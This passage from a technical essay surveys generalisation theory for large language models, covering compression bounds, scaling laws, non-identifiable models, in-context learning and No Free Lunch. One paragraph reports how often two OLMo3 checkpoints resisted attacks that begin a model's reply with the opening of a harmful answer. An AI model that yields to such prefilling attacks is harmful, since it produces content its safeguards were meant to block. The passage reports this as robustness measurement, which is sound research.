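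Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the swings. Scores on ten ordinary datasets were stable over the same period. The training data were randomly shuffled, so no checkpoint had followed a different curriculum. A single further training step hardly changed the answers, even with a large step size, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. The swings also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain them. This last check is less decisive than the others, because probabilities can also exaggerate moderate shifts. If the log-odds of the right answer against the tempting one move from 3 to −3, its probability falls from 95 to 5 per cent. The tests were designed to put two answers in competition, so a moderate shift between them may be enough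 to reverse the outcome.

Even so, the differences mattered outside these tests. Wen and colleagues chose one checkpoint that did well on them, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion, and gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions and the later one 29.8 per cent. After general training, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53 per cent of attacks that begin the model's reply with the opening words of a harmful answer, while the later one resisted 21 per cent.

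Their own explanation is that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determine which kind prevails. In a small experiment, they continued training on data selected to favour one kind or the other, and the behaviour settled in the intended direction. This supports the claim that the data matter, but they tried it on only one test and did not observe the circuits directly.

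In the first version of the study, from May 2026, Wen and colleagues also tested whether checkpoints with simpler internal solutions generalise better. For each measure of simplicity, they picked the layer where it correlated best with performance. The average correlations were between 0.45 and 0.54, but a random measure, with its layer picked in the same way, reached 0.4. Some checkpoints that generalised well looked simple and others looked complex. The researchers concluded that no single explanation based on simplicity, and no simple model of a phase transition, would account for pre-training.

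### Predicting the jump

If "emergent" means only that an ability appears suddenly, classical theory allows it and simple models show it too. The word describes a real gap in knowledge when it means that nobody foresaw the ability. Physicists could calculate the threshold for the binary perceptron in advance because they knew the task, the set of possible students and the distribution of inputs. Nobody has a comparable description of the tasks hidden in a language model's training text, or of the circuits that might solve them.

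The partial substitutes all depend on having seen the ability already. A threshold in pre-training loss helps forecast when the next model will pass an examination, but researchers can locate the threshold only after an earlier model has passed. Nanda and colleagues could track the rotation mechanism as it developed because they had first analysed a finished network, and even then they could not predict when the jump would come. Predicting an ability that no model has yet shown would require a theory for identifying it from the training data and estimating how much data, capacity and training time it needs.

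## Guarantees computed for language models

Classical theory can put an upper bound on how much worse a trained language model does on new text than on its training text. Wilson's defence of the theory relies on compression bounds, which had already worked for image networks. But until 2023, nobody had computed a bound that guaranteed a large language model would do better than random guessing.

### From a trained model to a bound

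Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) computed the first non-vacuous guarantee for a large language model in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They measured a trained model's average loss on its training text, compressed its weights and counted the bits in the result. They then put the loss, the number of bits and the number of training examples into the countable-hypothesis bound, which gives a weaker guarantee for a rule with a longer description.

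The bound requires independent examples, but each token in a text depends on the tokens before it. Lotfi and colleagues therefore counted each document as a single example, whose loss is the average over its tokens. This satisfies the requirement but wastes data, because a collection of nine billion tokens contains far fewer documents.

The other was that the bound requires a loss with a limited range. A language model's loss on a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to that token, and this grows without limit as p approaches zero. The remedy, called prediction smoothing, mixes the model's prediction with a uniform guess over the vocabulary of V tokens:

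p_smooth = (1 − s)·p + s/V

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If the smoothing parameter s is 0.1, the loss on a single token cannot exceed about 19 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to that token's loss. A larger s narrows the range of possible losses but makes the predictions worse, so the researchers chose the value that gave the best bound.

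They also needed far more compression than usual. They took a network with GPT-2's architecture and 124 million weights, whose random starting values a short seed can reproduce, and trained only a much smaller list of numbers that determined how the weights changed from those values. They rounded these numbers to a few levels and encoded them, then added the bits needed to record s and the other settings they had chosen. They measured the training loss on 10,000 random documents and added a small correction to the bound, which cut the computing time from three days on eight graphics processors to 45 minutes on one.

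The resulting bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. Without the special training method, the bound was 70.76. The guarantee was sound, but it covered the compressed model, and compression had made that model much worse. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, against 4.35 for an ordinary model of the same size, and it often wrote ungrammatical text.

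### Counting tokens instead of documents

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts every token as an example. For each token, it takes the difference between the model's actual loss and the average loss the model would have if the source repeatedly produced the next token after the same context. Whatever the context, this difference is zero on average, like a gambler's winnings from one round of a fair game. The gambler may base each bet on earlier results, but if the bets are limited, the average winnings per round still approach zero over many rounds. Azuma's inequality (1967) bounds how far from zero that average is likely to be, without requiring the rounds to be independent.

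The rest of the proof is the same as for the countable-hypothesis bound, and the result has the same form, with the number of tokens in place of n. Counting tokens gives many more examples, which makes the penalty per bit much smaller. The researchers could therefore use models that others had trained in the ordinary way and only round their weights. The table compares some of the bounds. Those for LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta, use two bits per weight and a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

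| Model | What counts as an example | Bound (bits per token) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 architecture, 124 million weights, specially trained | Document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million weights | Token | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | Token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | Token | 4.51 | 14.97 |
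| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | Token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The largest LLaMA2 model has the lowest training loss but the weakest guarantee. A rough calculation shows why. At two bits per weight, the 7-billion-weight model takes 14 billion bits to describe. With a loss range of 18 bits, the penalty is about

18 × √(0.69 × 14 billion / (2 × 1.2 trillion)) ≈ 1.1 bits per token

The model with 70 billion weights takes ten times as many bits to describe and is trained on the same number of tokens. Its penalty is therefore √10 times as large, or about 3.6 bits, which outweighs its better fit.

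Lotfi and colleagues used Markov chains to test whether such loose bounds reflect only word frequencies and common pairs of words. A Markov chain predicts the next token from a table of how often each token followed the preceding few. The best chain used one preceding token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. With four preceding tokens, the table was so large that the bound rose to 22.4 bits, well above random guessing. A GPT-2 model also limited to four tokens of context had a bound of 7.9 bits.

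To count tokens, the researchers had to keep the contexts in the training text fixed. The bound therefore limits the average loss on fresh next tokens after those contexts, and does not cover new contexts. This is still a demanding test, because most contexts allow many continuations and a model that had memorised the one that occurred would do badly on the others. The researchers also approximated this loss for GPT-2 models of four sizes and found a correlation of about 98 per cent with the models' accuracy on other language tasks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost anything that improves steadily with size would correlate strongly across four models.

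### The Chinchilla scaling law

The LLaMA2 bounds weaken with size partly because the amount of data stays the same. In practice, developers tend to train larger models on more text, and they use scaling laws to decide how much. The Chinchilla law, named after a DeepMind model from 2022, gives the expected loss of a model with N weights trained on D tokens as

R = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the dataset grows. Researchers estimate all the constants from training runs.

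The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of weights, N, times the number of training tokens, D. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The exponents α and β are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, the best ratio of N to D is the same for every budget, so a developer with four times the computing power should double both the model size and the amount of data. The estimated ratio is about one weight for every 20 tokens.

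The law summarises experimental results but does not explain them. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, point out that the law could keep holding only if the generalisation gap kept shrinking as models grew, because otherwise the gap would eventually dominate the loss. They looked for a bound that would show why the gap shrinks.

### The bound of Finzi and colleagues, term by term

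Their theorem concerns a model whose weights have been rounded to b bits each and whose predictions have been smoothed. With high probability, its expected next-token loss R, averaged over the training contexts, satisfies

R ≤ R̂ + C log V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (R̂_q − R̂)

Here R̂ is the training loss of the original model and R̂_q is its training loss after rounding. The complexity C is the length of the model's description per training token:

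C = (N/D)·b·log 2

plus a negligible term for the confidence level. All logarithms are natural, so the loss is in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.

Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three bits per weight and one weight for every 20 training tokens. C is then 3 × 0.69/20, or about 0.10, which they round up to 1/9.

| Term | What it measures | Size in nats per token |
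|---|---|---|
| C log V | Description length, multiplied by the loss of random guessing (about 11) | 1.22 |
| Σ√C | How much the loss varies around the value the model itself expects, with Σ about 0.1 | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | Cost of smoothing | 0.47 |
| R̂_q − R̂ | Rise in training loss from rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Total | | about 1.8 |

A typical training loss is about 2 nats, so the model's loss on fresh tokens is at most about 3.8. Random guessing gives 11, so the guarantee is far from vacuous, but the loss on fresh tokens could still be nearly twice the training loss. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 to choosing among about 45.

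Most of the improvement over the earlier token bound comes from the first term. Azuma's inequality allows for the loss to vary over its whole range at every token, which leads to a penalty proportional to √C. In this example, that penalty would be at least 11 × √(1/18), or 2.6 nats. The new proof uses the loss's measured variation instead. Because that variation is small, the main penalty is proportional to C, which is smaller than √C when C is below 1.

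### Why the bound tightens with scale

Finzi and colleagues tested the theorem on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Pythia's training data and checkpoints from throughout training are public, so the researchers could use the checkpoint at which each model had seen about 20 tokens per weight. They rounded the weights to four bits each and left out the largest model because the rounding did not work properly on it. Among the other models, both the bound and the training loss fell as model size increased.

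Two terms account for the fall. The variation Σ followed the curve 0.27 + 8337·N^(−0.54), which gives about 0.75 for 70 million weights and 0.39 for a billion. (Both exceed the worked example's 0.1, but using them there would add only about 0.1 to 0.2 nats to the total.) The other term fell because rounding did less damage to larger models.

The two biggest terms, C log V and √(2C), did not shrink. With four bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, C is the same for every model, so the two terms together stay at about 2 nats. On this evidence alone, the guaranteed gap could not fall below about 2 nats, however large the model.

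For it to fall further, larger models must need fewer bits per weight. Finzi and colleagues argue that they do, using a thought experiment about sending the training text. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each piece of text using the current model, and both then train on that piece, so their models remain identical. By the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model. The total message length is the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting the length of the text when encoded with the trained model gives an estimate of the information in the model. If the loss averaged 2.5 nats per token over training and ended at 2.3, the model would contain about 0.2 nats of information per training token, however many weights it had.

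If the loss follows the Chinchilla law, this estimate is proportional to D^(−β) per token. With β at 0.37, ten times as much data would reduce C to about 43 per cent of its value. For models of Pythia's size, the method gives looser bounds than counting rounded weights, and Finzi and colleagues expect it to give tighter ones only at 20 to 30 billion weights. The subtraction is also estimated rather than proved. *Requential Coding* (2026) has since obtained bounds from a valid code for the model, using training data that a model generates itself. With 20 tokens per weight, the guaranteed gap fell to 0.26 nats per token for a model with 247 million weights, while bounds based on rounding an ordinary model's weights got worse with size.

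The message argument takes the shape of the training curve as given, so it cannot explain that shape. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of the model's complexity depends on how the loss fell during training. They have shown that the scaling law is consistent with a shrinking generalisation gap, but why natural text produces such a law remains an open question.

### Fine-tuning and prompts

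A fine-tuned model can have a much shorter description. The pre-trained model exists before anyone draws the fine-tuning examples, so it can serve as part of the code, and only the changes to it count towards the length of the description.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this to a common way of training models to reason. The model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, for instance by running tests on code, and training makes successful answers more likely. Because the model picks its tokens at random, it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The researchers therefore draw the random numbers in advance. At each step, they add a separate random number to each possible token's score and take the token with the highest total. If these numbers come from a suitable distribution,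 each token is as likely to be chosen as before, but the answer is now a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model, so the usual proof applies.

They first trained a teacher model without limiting its size. They then trained a student to imitate it, using the same 4-billion-weight base model but only 3,984 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The student's update to the base model took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits to store, less than a kilobyte. For mathematics, with 456,285 training problems and an update of 7,726 bits, the formula gives a penalty of about 8.6 percentage points. Estimating the accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems adds about 2.2 points.

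Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student model's. The students were 84 to 97 per cent as accurate as their teachers. Unlike the bounds for pre-training, these guarantees cover complete answers to new problems, which is closer to what users care about.

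Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, computed similar guarantees for models that decide whether another model's output is safe. With LoRA, a standard method of fine-tuning, every bound was vacuous, even with 300,567 labelled examples. The updates took at least 800,000 bits, or about 2.7 bits for each yes-or-no label, which is more than enough to store the labels. An update with very few adjustable numbers lowered the guaranteed error rate on the same data to between 16.9 and 22.6 per cent, but raised the measured error by 2.1 to 6.7 points. On a smaller dataset, 792 examples were enough for a non-vacuous bound. The tightness of the bounds depended more on the length of the update than on the size of the underlying model.

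A prompt can be an even shorter description. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) treats each possible prompt as a rule and uses the probability that a language model gives to its wording as the rule's prior weight. Earlier work had used the same idea to get bounds within a few percentage points of the true error, but with thousands of examples. Madras and colleagues had only 150 to 300 comments to classify as hate speech or not. When they searched for the most accurate prompt, they got a long definition with a vacuous bound of 1.63. When they instead searched for the lowest bound and told the language model what kind of task to expect, they got "Is this hate speech?", with a bound of 0.468 at 90 per cent confidence. That is only slightly below the 0.5 error of a coin toss, although the prompt's measured test error was 0.112.

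*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents that do machine-learning research. An agent may overfit to validation data by consulting them many times. If it must pass on its findings in a message of limited length, the number of possible messages is finite, so the finite-class bound applies however the agent searched. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 50,000 validation examples, the bound allows a gap of about 5 points for a 20-token message and about 47 points for a 2,000-token message.

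A test set usually gives a better figure for a model's error rate than a compression bound does. For a model fixed in advance, 10,000 fresh labelled examples determine the error rate to within about 1.2 points at 95 per cent confidence, however long the model's description is. Compression bounds are useful in practice when labels are scarce, because all the labelled examples can be used for training. They are mainly valuable as explanations, because they connect good performance on new data to a property of the trained model, which a test score does not.

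### What the guarantees cover

For a pre-trained model, the bound limits the average loss on the next token, for contexts from the training text and continuations from the same source. It applies to a compressed and smoothed copy of the model rather than the original. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) give a bound for the original model, at least for classifiers. They bound the error of a simple stand-in and add the rate at which it disagrees with the original on fresh, unlabelled data. If the stand-in is wrong on at most 10 per cent of cases and the two disagree on 3 per cent, the original is wrong on at most 13 per cent, plus an allowance for sampling error.

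These results count against the claim that large models refute classical theory. A non-vacuous generalisation bound holds for a model with 70 billion weights, and its proof combines a prior over rules with an inequality from the 1960s.

The bounds for fine-tuning take the base model as given, so they explain less than their tightness suggests. An update of less than a kilobyte can improve a model's mathematics only because the base model already contains most of what it needs. The bounds also require the base model to be independent of the fine-tuning examples, a condition that would fail if some of the problems had appeared in the pre-training text.

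All these guarantees become invalid if the data source changes. Lamb and colleagues note that they would have to recompute theirs if developers changed even the monitored model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives. Zhu and colleagues need labelled problems from a new subject to cover it, which amounts to using a test set.

Next-token loss is also an imperfect measure of what people want from a model. Lotfi and colleagues found weaker bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA2 than for the originals, because training for dialogue had made them worse at predicting ordinary text. Average loss also changes little when a model fails at a rare task. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to some task, and a model's loss on those tokens rises from 1 nat to 11, the level of random guessing. Its average loss rises by 0.0001 nats, while the bound in the worked example leaves room for 1.8,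 so the model could lose the ability entirely and still satisfy the bound.

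## Models with the same test loss that behave differently

The bounds for pre-trained models allow a large gap between training loss and test loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* that even if this gap were closed completely, so that a language model predicted new text from its training source as well as any model could, much of the model's behaviour would still be undetermined.

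Because of the random-label experiments, theorists turned to what Reizinger and colleagues call the interpolation regime. Many settings of a network's weights minimise the training loss, and the question is whether training finds one that also has a low test loss. In the saturation regime, a term from Liu, Xie and colleagues' *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), the model has minimised the test loss too, and many different models share that minimum. Statisticians call a model non-identifiable if even unlimited data cannot single it out. Reizinger and colleagues say that non-identifiability is well known but that its consequences for language models have had too little attention, and they work through three cases.

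### Prompts that never occur

Let p be the source of the text and q the model. The expected loss of q is the entropy of p, which no model can change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

summed over all sequences x. Since p and q both build a sequence one token at a time, the logarithm splits into a sum over positions, which gives

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · KL(p(next token | s) ‖ q(next token | s))

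where s runs over every possible beginning of a sequence. Each beginning counts in proportion to its probability. If p(s) = 0, its contribution is zero whatever q predicts next. A language model still computes next-token probabilities after such a beginning, but they have no effect on the test loss.

To see how models complete prompts that the training loss doesn't cover, Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Every string obeys two rules: it has as many a's as b's, and no a follows a b. The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, so it has zero probability under the training distribution. A model can still satisfy the first rule by adding bb, but the loss doesn't favour this completion over any other.

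Transformers trained in the ordinary way nevertheless followed the counting rule on 43.7 per cent of impossible prompts, averaged over 20 runs. The researchers also trained transformers with an extra loss term that used either misleading or helpful completions of such prompts.

| Training | Test loss | Completions that follow the counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With misleading examples | 0.0223 | 0% |
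| With helpful examples | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are not exactly equal, and the lower ones go with the higher accuracies, but a larger experiment suggests that this is a coincidence. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) compared five architectures on six artificial languages. On the same strings of a's and b's, transformers had a test loss of 0.022 and followed the counting rule on 66 per cent of impossible prompts. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, followed it on 38 per cent, and Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer, on 30 per cent, although both had a lower loss of 0.019. All three architectures followed both rules perfectly on possible prompts.

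Mészáros and colleagues report the best accuracy reached during training, which may be why their figure for transformers is higher than 43.7 per cent. They also use a different baseline. Reizinger and colleagues set chance at zero, the score of an untrained network, whereas a model that picks every token at random would score 15 per cent. Ordinary training did nearly three times as well as that, which is still a clear effect.

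Since the loss cannot explain this, the cause must lie in the architecture or the training procedure. Mészáros and colleagues found that their transformer first learned that a's come before b's, and only later that there are equally many of each. They attribute this order to a preference for simple rules. Behaviour that the loss does not determine can also be quite regular in models of natural language. *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?* found that in English, Finnish and Mandarin, networks' predictions in unfamiliar contexts were close to a weighted combination of two simpler predictions, one based on individual words and the other on sentence structure.

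### Learning a task from the prompt

Given the text "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:", a language model will usually continue with "Nairobi". This ability to infer a task from examples, without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed one popular explanation in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021).

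They assume that every training document has a hidden concept θ, which the source draws at random before generating the text. The text itself comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. To predict the next token as well as possible, a model must infer the concept from the text so far. With a finite number of concepts, the best prediction is

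p(next | prompt) = Σ p(next | prompt, θ) · p(θ | prompt)

where the sum runs over the concepts and, by Bayes' rule, p(θ | prompt) is proportional to p(prompt | θ) · p(θ). Suppose there are two concepts, the right one accounts for only 1 document in 100, and each example in the prompt is four times as likely under it. After five examples, the odds in its favour are 4⁵ to 99, or about 10 to 1. Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples the model's top answer is the right one, provided that the concepts are sufficiently distinguishable and some further conditions hold. The proof is harder than this calculation because a prompt made of separate examples does not look like a typical training document.

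Reizinger and colleagues use that last fact against the explanation. They start with a source p for which the theorem holds and construct a model q that lacks the ability. It copies p except after prompts that consist of n examples and a question, where it swaps the probabilities of the best and second-best answers. If these probabilities are u and v, the formula for the divergence gives

KL(p‖q) = P(prompts of this form) · (u − v) log(u/v)

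For u = 0.9 and v = 0.05, the second factor is about 2.5 nats. The first factor shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. So for any ε, there is a prompt length at which q is within ε of p and still gives the wrong answer. Reizinger and colleagues call such a property ε-non-identifiable.

The proof constructs a different q for each number of examples, but a single model could fail for every number of examples beyond some point, because the resulting increases in loss add up to a small total. A more important limitation is that there is no evident reason why gradient descent would find q. The proof shows that a low loss does not guarantee in-context learning, but it does not show that failure is likely.

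Other theories look for the mechanism inside the network. Take example inputs xᵢ with answers yᵢ. One step of gradient descent on a linear model that starts from zero gives, for a new input x, the prediction

η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

where η is the step size. A simplified attention layer can compute this sum directly, by comparing the new input with each example and adding up the answers, weighted by similarity. Theorists have shown that such layers, trained on regression problems, learn to do this. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) starts from Xie and colleagues' setting and arrives at a similarity-weighted average of the examples' answers. The two accounts are closer than their names suggest, since xᵢ · x is itself a measure of similarity.

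Reizinger and colleagues object that all such theories depend on particular weights or training data and lose their guarantees if either changes slightly. Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), still lists in-context learning among the phenomena that are hard to fit into a single framework.

### Where Bayesian inference gives the wrong answer, or none

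The Bayesian account works well in the setting it was designed for. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cites experiments in which small transformers, trained on controlled tasks, approximate exact Bayesian predictions. It also notes that Xie and colleagues' theorem does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts. Large language models depart measurably from exact Bayesian updating. For instance, the order of the examples affects their predictions even when it carries no information.

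*A Research Question*, a note by Reizinger's co-author Ferenc Huszár, describes a simple test. Every training sequence is a mix of two symbols, and the first makes up either two thirds or one third of the sequence on average. The prompt, however, comes from a source that produces both equally often. Each occurrence of the first symbol doubles the odds that its share is two thirds rather than one third, and each occurrence of the second halves them. If the first symbol appears 55 times in 100, the odds are 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. An exact Bayesian would therefore predict the first symbol with a probability of nearly two thirds, although the best prediction is one half.

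Doing better or worse than this has little effect on a model's training loss, because exactly balanced sequences make up about 0.02 per cent of training sequences of 100 symbols and fewer than one in 10²⁷ of those with 1,000 symbols.

*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) reports small experiments of this kind. The transformers were less prone than exact Bayesian inference to settle on a single concept, which can be an advantage when none of the concepts is right. They could also combine rules correctly on prompts to which every concept in the training mixture gives a probability of zero. Bayes' rule makes no prediction for such prompts because it requires dividing zero by zero. A companion paper, *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, reports the same ability.

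These results rule out Bayesian inference over the training mixture as a complete explanation. A Bayesian learner could still behave this way if its prior included rules that no training document follows, but then the prior would explain the behaviour. These follow-up experiments all come from the same group and use small models, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to commercial language models.

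### The same function with different weights

In the third case, two networks give identical answers to every prompt but respond differently to further training. A network with two inputs and the output

a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂

is enough to show how. Let network A have a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.1, let network B have a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 1, and let b₁ and b₂ be zero in both. Both networks then output zero for every input. Now fine-tune each of them, by gradient descent with very small steps, on one example with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a target of 1.

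The gradient for each b is proportional to the a that multiplies it, so the coefficients a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ grow in the ratio a₁² to a₂², or 100 to 1 in network A. Both networks eventually fit the example perfectly, A with coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01 and B with 0.01 and 0.99. For a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, A now outputs 0.99 and B outputs 0.01. Nobody could have predicted this difference by testing the original networks' outputs, which is one reason the effects of fine-tuning on harmful data are hard to foresee.

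Liu and colleagues found a related effect in transformers trained to fill in missing words. The text came from an artificial grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations to identify hidden grammatical categories. One network had an extra training objective designed to make this classification less accurate. They also tested a "lookup table", a hypothetical network whose internal representation of a sentence is just the list of correct probabilities.

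| Network | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, first task | Accuracy, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil later use | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the worst accuracy despite its perfect loss. The accuracies differ because the classifier uses the network's internal representations, which the loss constrains only through the predictions they lead to. Unfamiliar inputs are not the cause, since the test sentences came from the same source as the training text. Among networks with almost the same loss, larger ones also had more useful representations, which raised accuracy on one task from 40.4 to 50.5 per cent.

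Liu and colleagues partly explain why ordinary training does well here. Even a perfect model cannot be certain of a missing word, so each batch of text keeps changing the weights after the average loss has stopped falling. They prove, under assumptions about the shape of the loss, that these changes move the weights towards flatter regions, and in their experiments the flatter networks had more useful representations. Flatness cannot be the whole explanation, because networks A and B above are mirror images and are equally flat if both inputs vary equally in the original training data.

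### How much real text leaves open

Real text contains many misprints, fragments and nonsense strings, so hardly any prompt has a probability of exactly zero. If every prompt has some probability, only one set of next-token predictions minimises the test loss, and the argument about impossible prompts no longer applies as it stands. For real language models, the claim that models with the same test loss can behave differently therefore depends mainly on the ε version and on differences between networks that compute the same function.

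The formula for the divergence also shows which failures a low loss rules out. If a failure adds δ nats to the loss each time it occurs and affects a fraction π of all contexts, it adds πδ to the average loss. A model within ε of the minimum can therefore have such a failure in at most a fraction ε/δ of contexts. With ε = 0.01 nats per token and δ = 2.5, that is 0.4 per cent, or 4 billion tokens in a corpus of a trillion. A model could fail on a whole field of specialist knowledge and stay within that limit, but it could not lack an ability that it needs on every page.

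The result about in-context learning is weaker for web text than for Xie and colleagues' model of text. In their model, a long series of unrelated examples can arise only by chance, so its probability shrinks exponentially as it gets longer. On the web, people write glossaries, quizzes and tables on purpose, and a model that gave the second-best answer in all of them would have a noticeably higher loss. The construction adds little to the loss only if the model fails on kinds of task that are rare in the corpus, which may be the ones users most need help with.

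A prompt can have positive probability and still almost never occur. At 2 nats per token, a typical passage of 100 tokens has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, so almost every prompt of that length is new. The average loss is informative about a new prompt only if the model treats it the way it treats similar prompts, which depends on the model's inductive bias.

Nor do near-equal losses guarantee similar behaviour on ordinary prompts. One of the languages that Mészáros and colleagues used consists of b's followed by an even number of a's. LSTMs completed every possible prompt with an even number of a's, while transformers did so for only 16 per cent, although their test losses were 0.037 and 0.039. (The transformers' results varied widely between runs.)

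It is hard to establish whether real models are near the minimum loss, because nobody knows the exact entropy of natural text. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reaching the saturation regime on real large-scale data was computationally challenging. The best evidence from a large model is indirect. Wen and colleagues found that neighbouring OLMo3 checkpoints had stable scores on ordinary datasets, but their scores varied widely on a test in which a shallow pattern conflicted with the right answer. Stable scores are not the same as equal losses, but the result suggests that the problem extends beyond strings of a's and b's.

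### A different question from the classical one

None of this contradicts a classical theorem, and Reizinger and colleagues accept that large language models generalise in the classical sense. But they argue that the theory is insufficient for studying a model's other properties. They want theorists to replace average risk with more specific measures, such as how well a model extrapolates a rule or how many examples it needs for fine-tuning.

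Once someone has chosen such a measure, much of the classical theory applies again. A researcher could draw impossible prompts from a fixed source and count every completion that breaks the counting rule as an error. The usual bounds would then limit the gap between the error rate on a sample of these prompts and the rate on new ones. The transformers trained with helpful examples had in effect received this kind of training. But the researcher must decide in advance which prompts matter and which completions are correct, and a bound on next-token loss doesn't specify either.

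Mguni and colleagues give an example in which the developers' loss and the user's loss conflict even with unlimited data. Their model estimates the probability that a patient needs urgent care, but a safety rule limits the probability it may report. If the true probability is 0.8 and the limit is 0.5, the best permitted answer adds about 0.19 nats to the user's average loss, even if the model is perfect by its developers' measure.

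Researchers can use other evidence to distinguish models with the same test loss. Philosophers of language have long discussed a similar problem, as *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) recounts. A speaker might understand a language of 100 sentences by combining the meanings of words, or by following a separate rule for each sentence. A list of the sentences and their meanings fits both explanations. Gareth Evans argued that empirical evidence could still favour one of them, and in principle an investigator could look for the structure in the speaker's internal states. Researchers can do this with a neural network, as Nanda and colleagues did when they found the rotation mechanism in a network that adds modulo 113. They can also test a model on prompts that its training source would never produce, which is how Reizinger and colleagues distinguished their three kinds of transformer.

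## Inputs unlike the training data: what can be proved and what must be assumed

The transformers trained on strings of a's and b's often completed impossible prompts sensibly, although their loss did not require it. Nobody could have proved from the training data alone that they would. Ebtekar and colleagues trace the reason to David Hume, who asked in the eighteenth century why past observations should tell us anything about future ones. In machine learning, the same difficulty appears in the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert set out in a 1996 paper.

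### Nineteen values, three observations

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the result with an unknown function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. Someone observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and wants to know f(0). Sixteen values are still unknown, with 19 possibilities each, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the observations. Exactly one in 19 of them has f(0) = 0, one in 19 has f(0) = 1, and so on. Any guess at f(0) is therefore wrong for 18 out of every 19 functions that fit, whatever method produced it. The same counting argument proves the result for any number of inputs, outputs and observations.

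Suppose we know that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and that numbers wrap around after 18. Both f(x) = x, which most people would guess, and the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit these values, but the cubic's value at 0 is 9. The line belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form a₁x + a₀. The cubic also belongs to a class of 361, those of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, and the finite-class bound from classical theory gives both classes the same guarantee. The theory seems to favour the line only if we treat the cubic as one of the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, because a larger class is more likely to contain a function that fits by luck.

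The second class can reproduce f(x) = x at three different inputs only if the inputs add up to 4, 23 or 42, which is true of one set of three in 19. The inputs 4, 8 and 11 meet this condition because they add up to 23. The straight lines can reproduce the cubic at three inputs under exactly the same condition. So although the second class looks rigged, the straight lines would look rigged to someone who started out expecting cubics of this kind.

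### Whether experience can supply the bias

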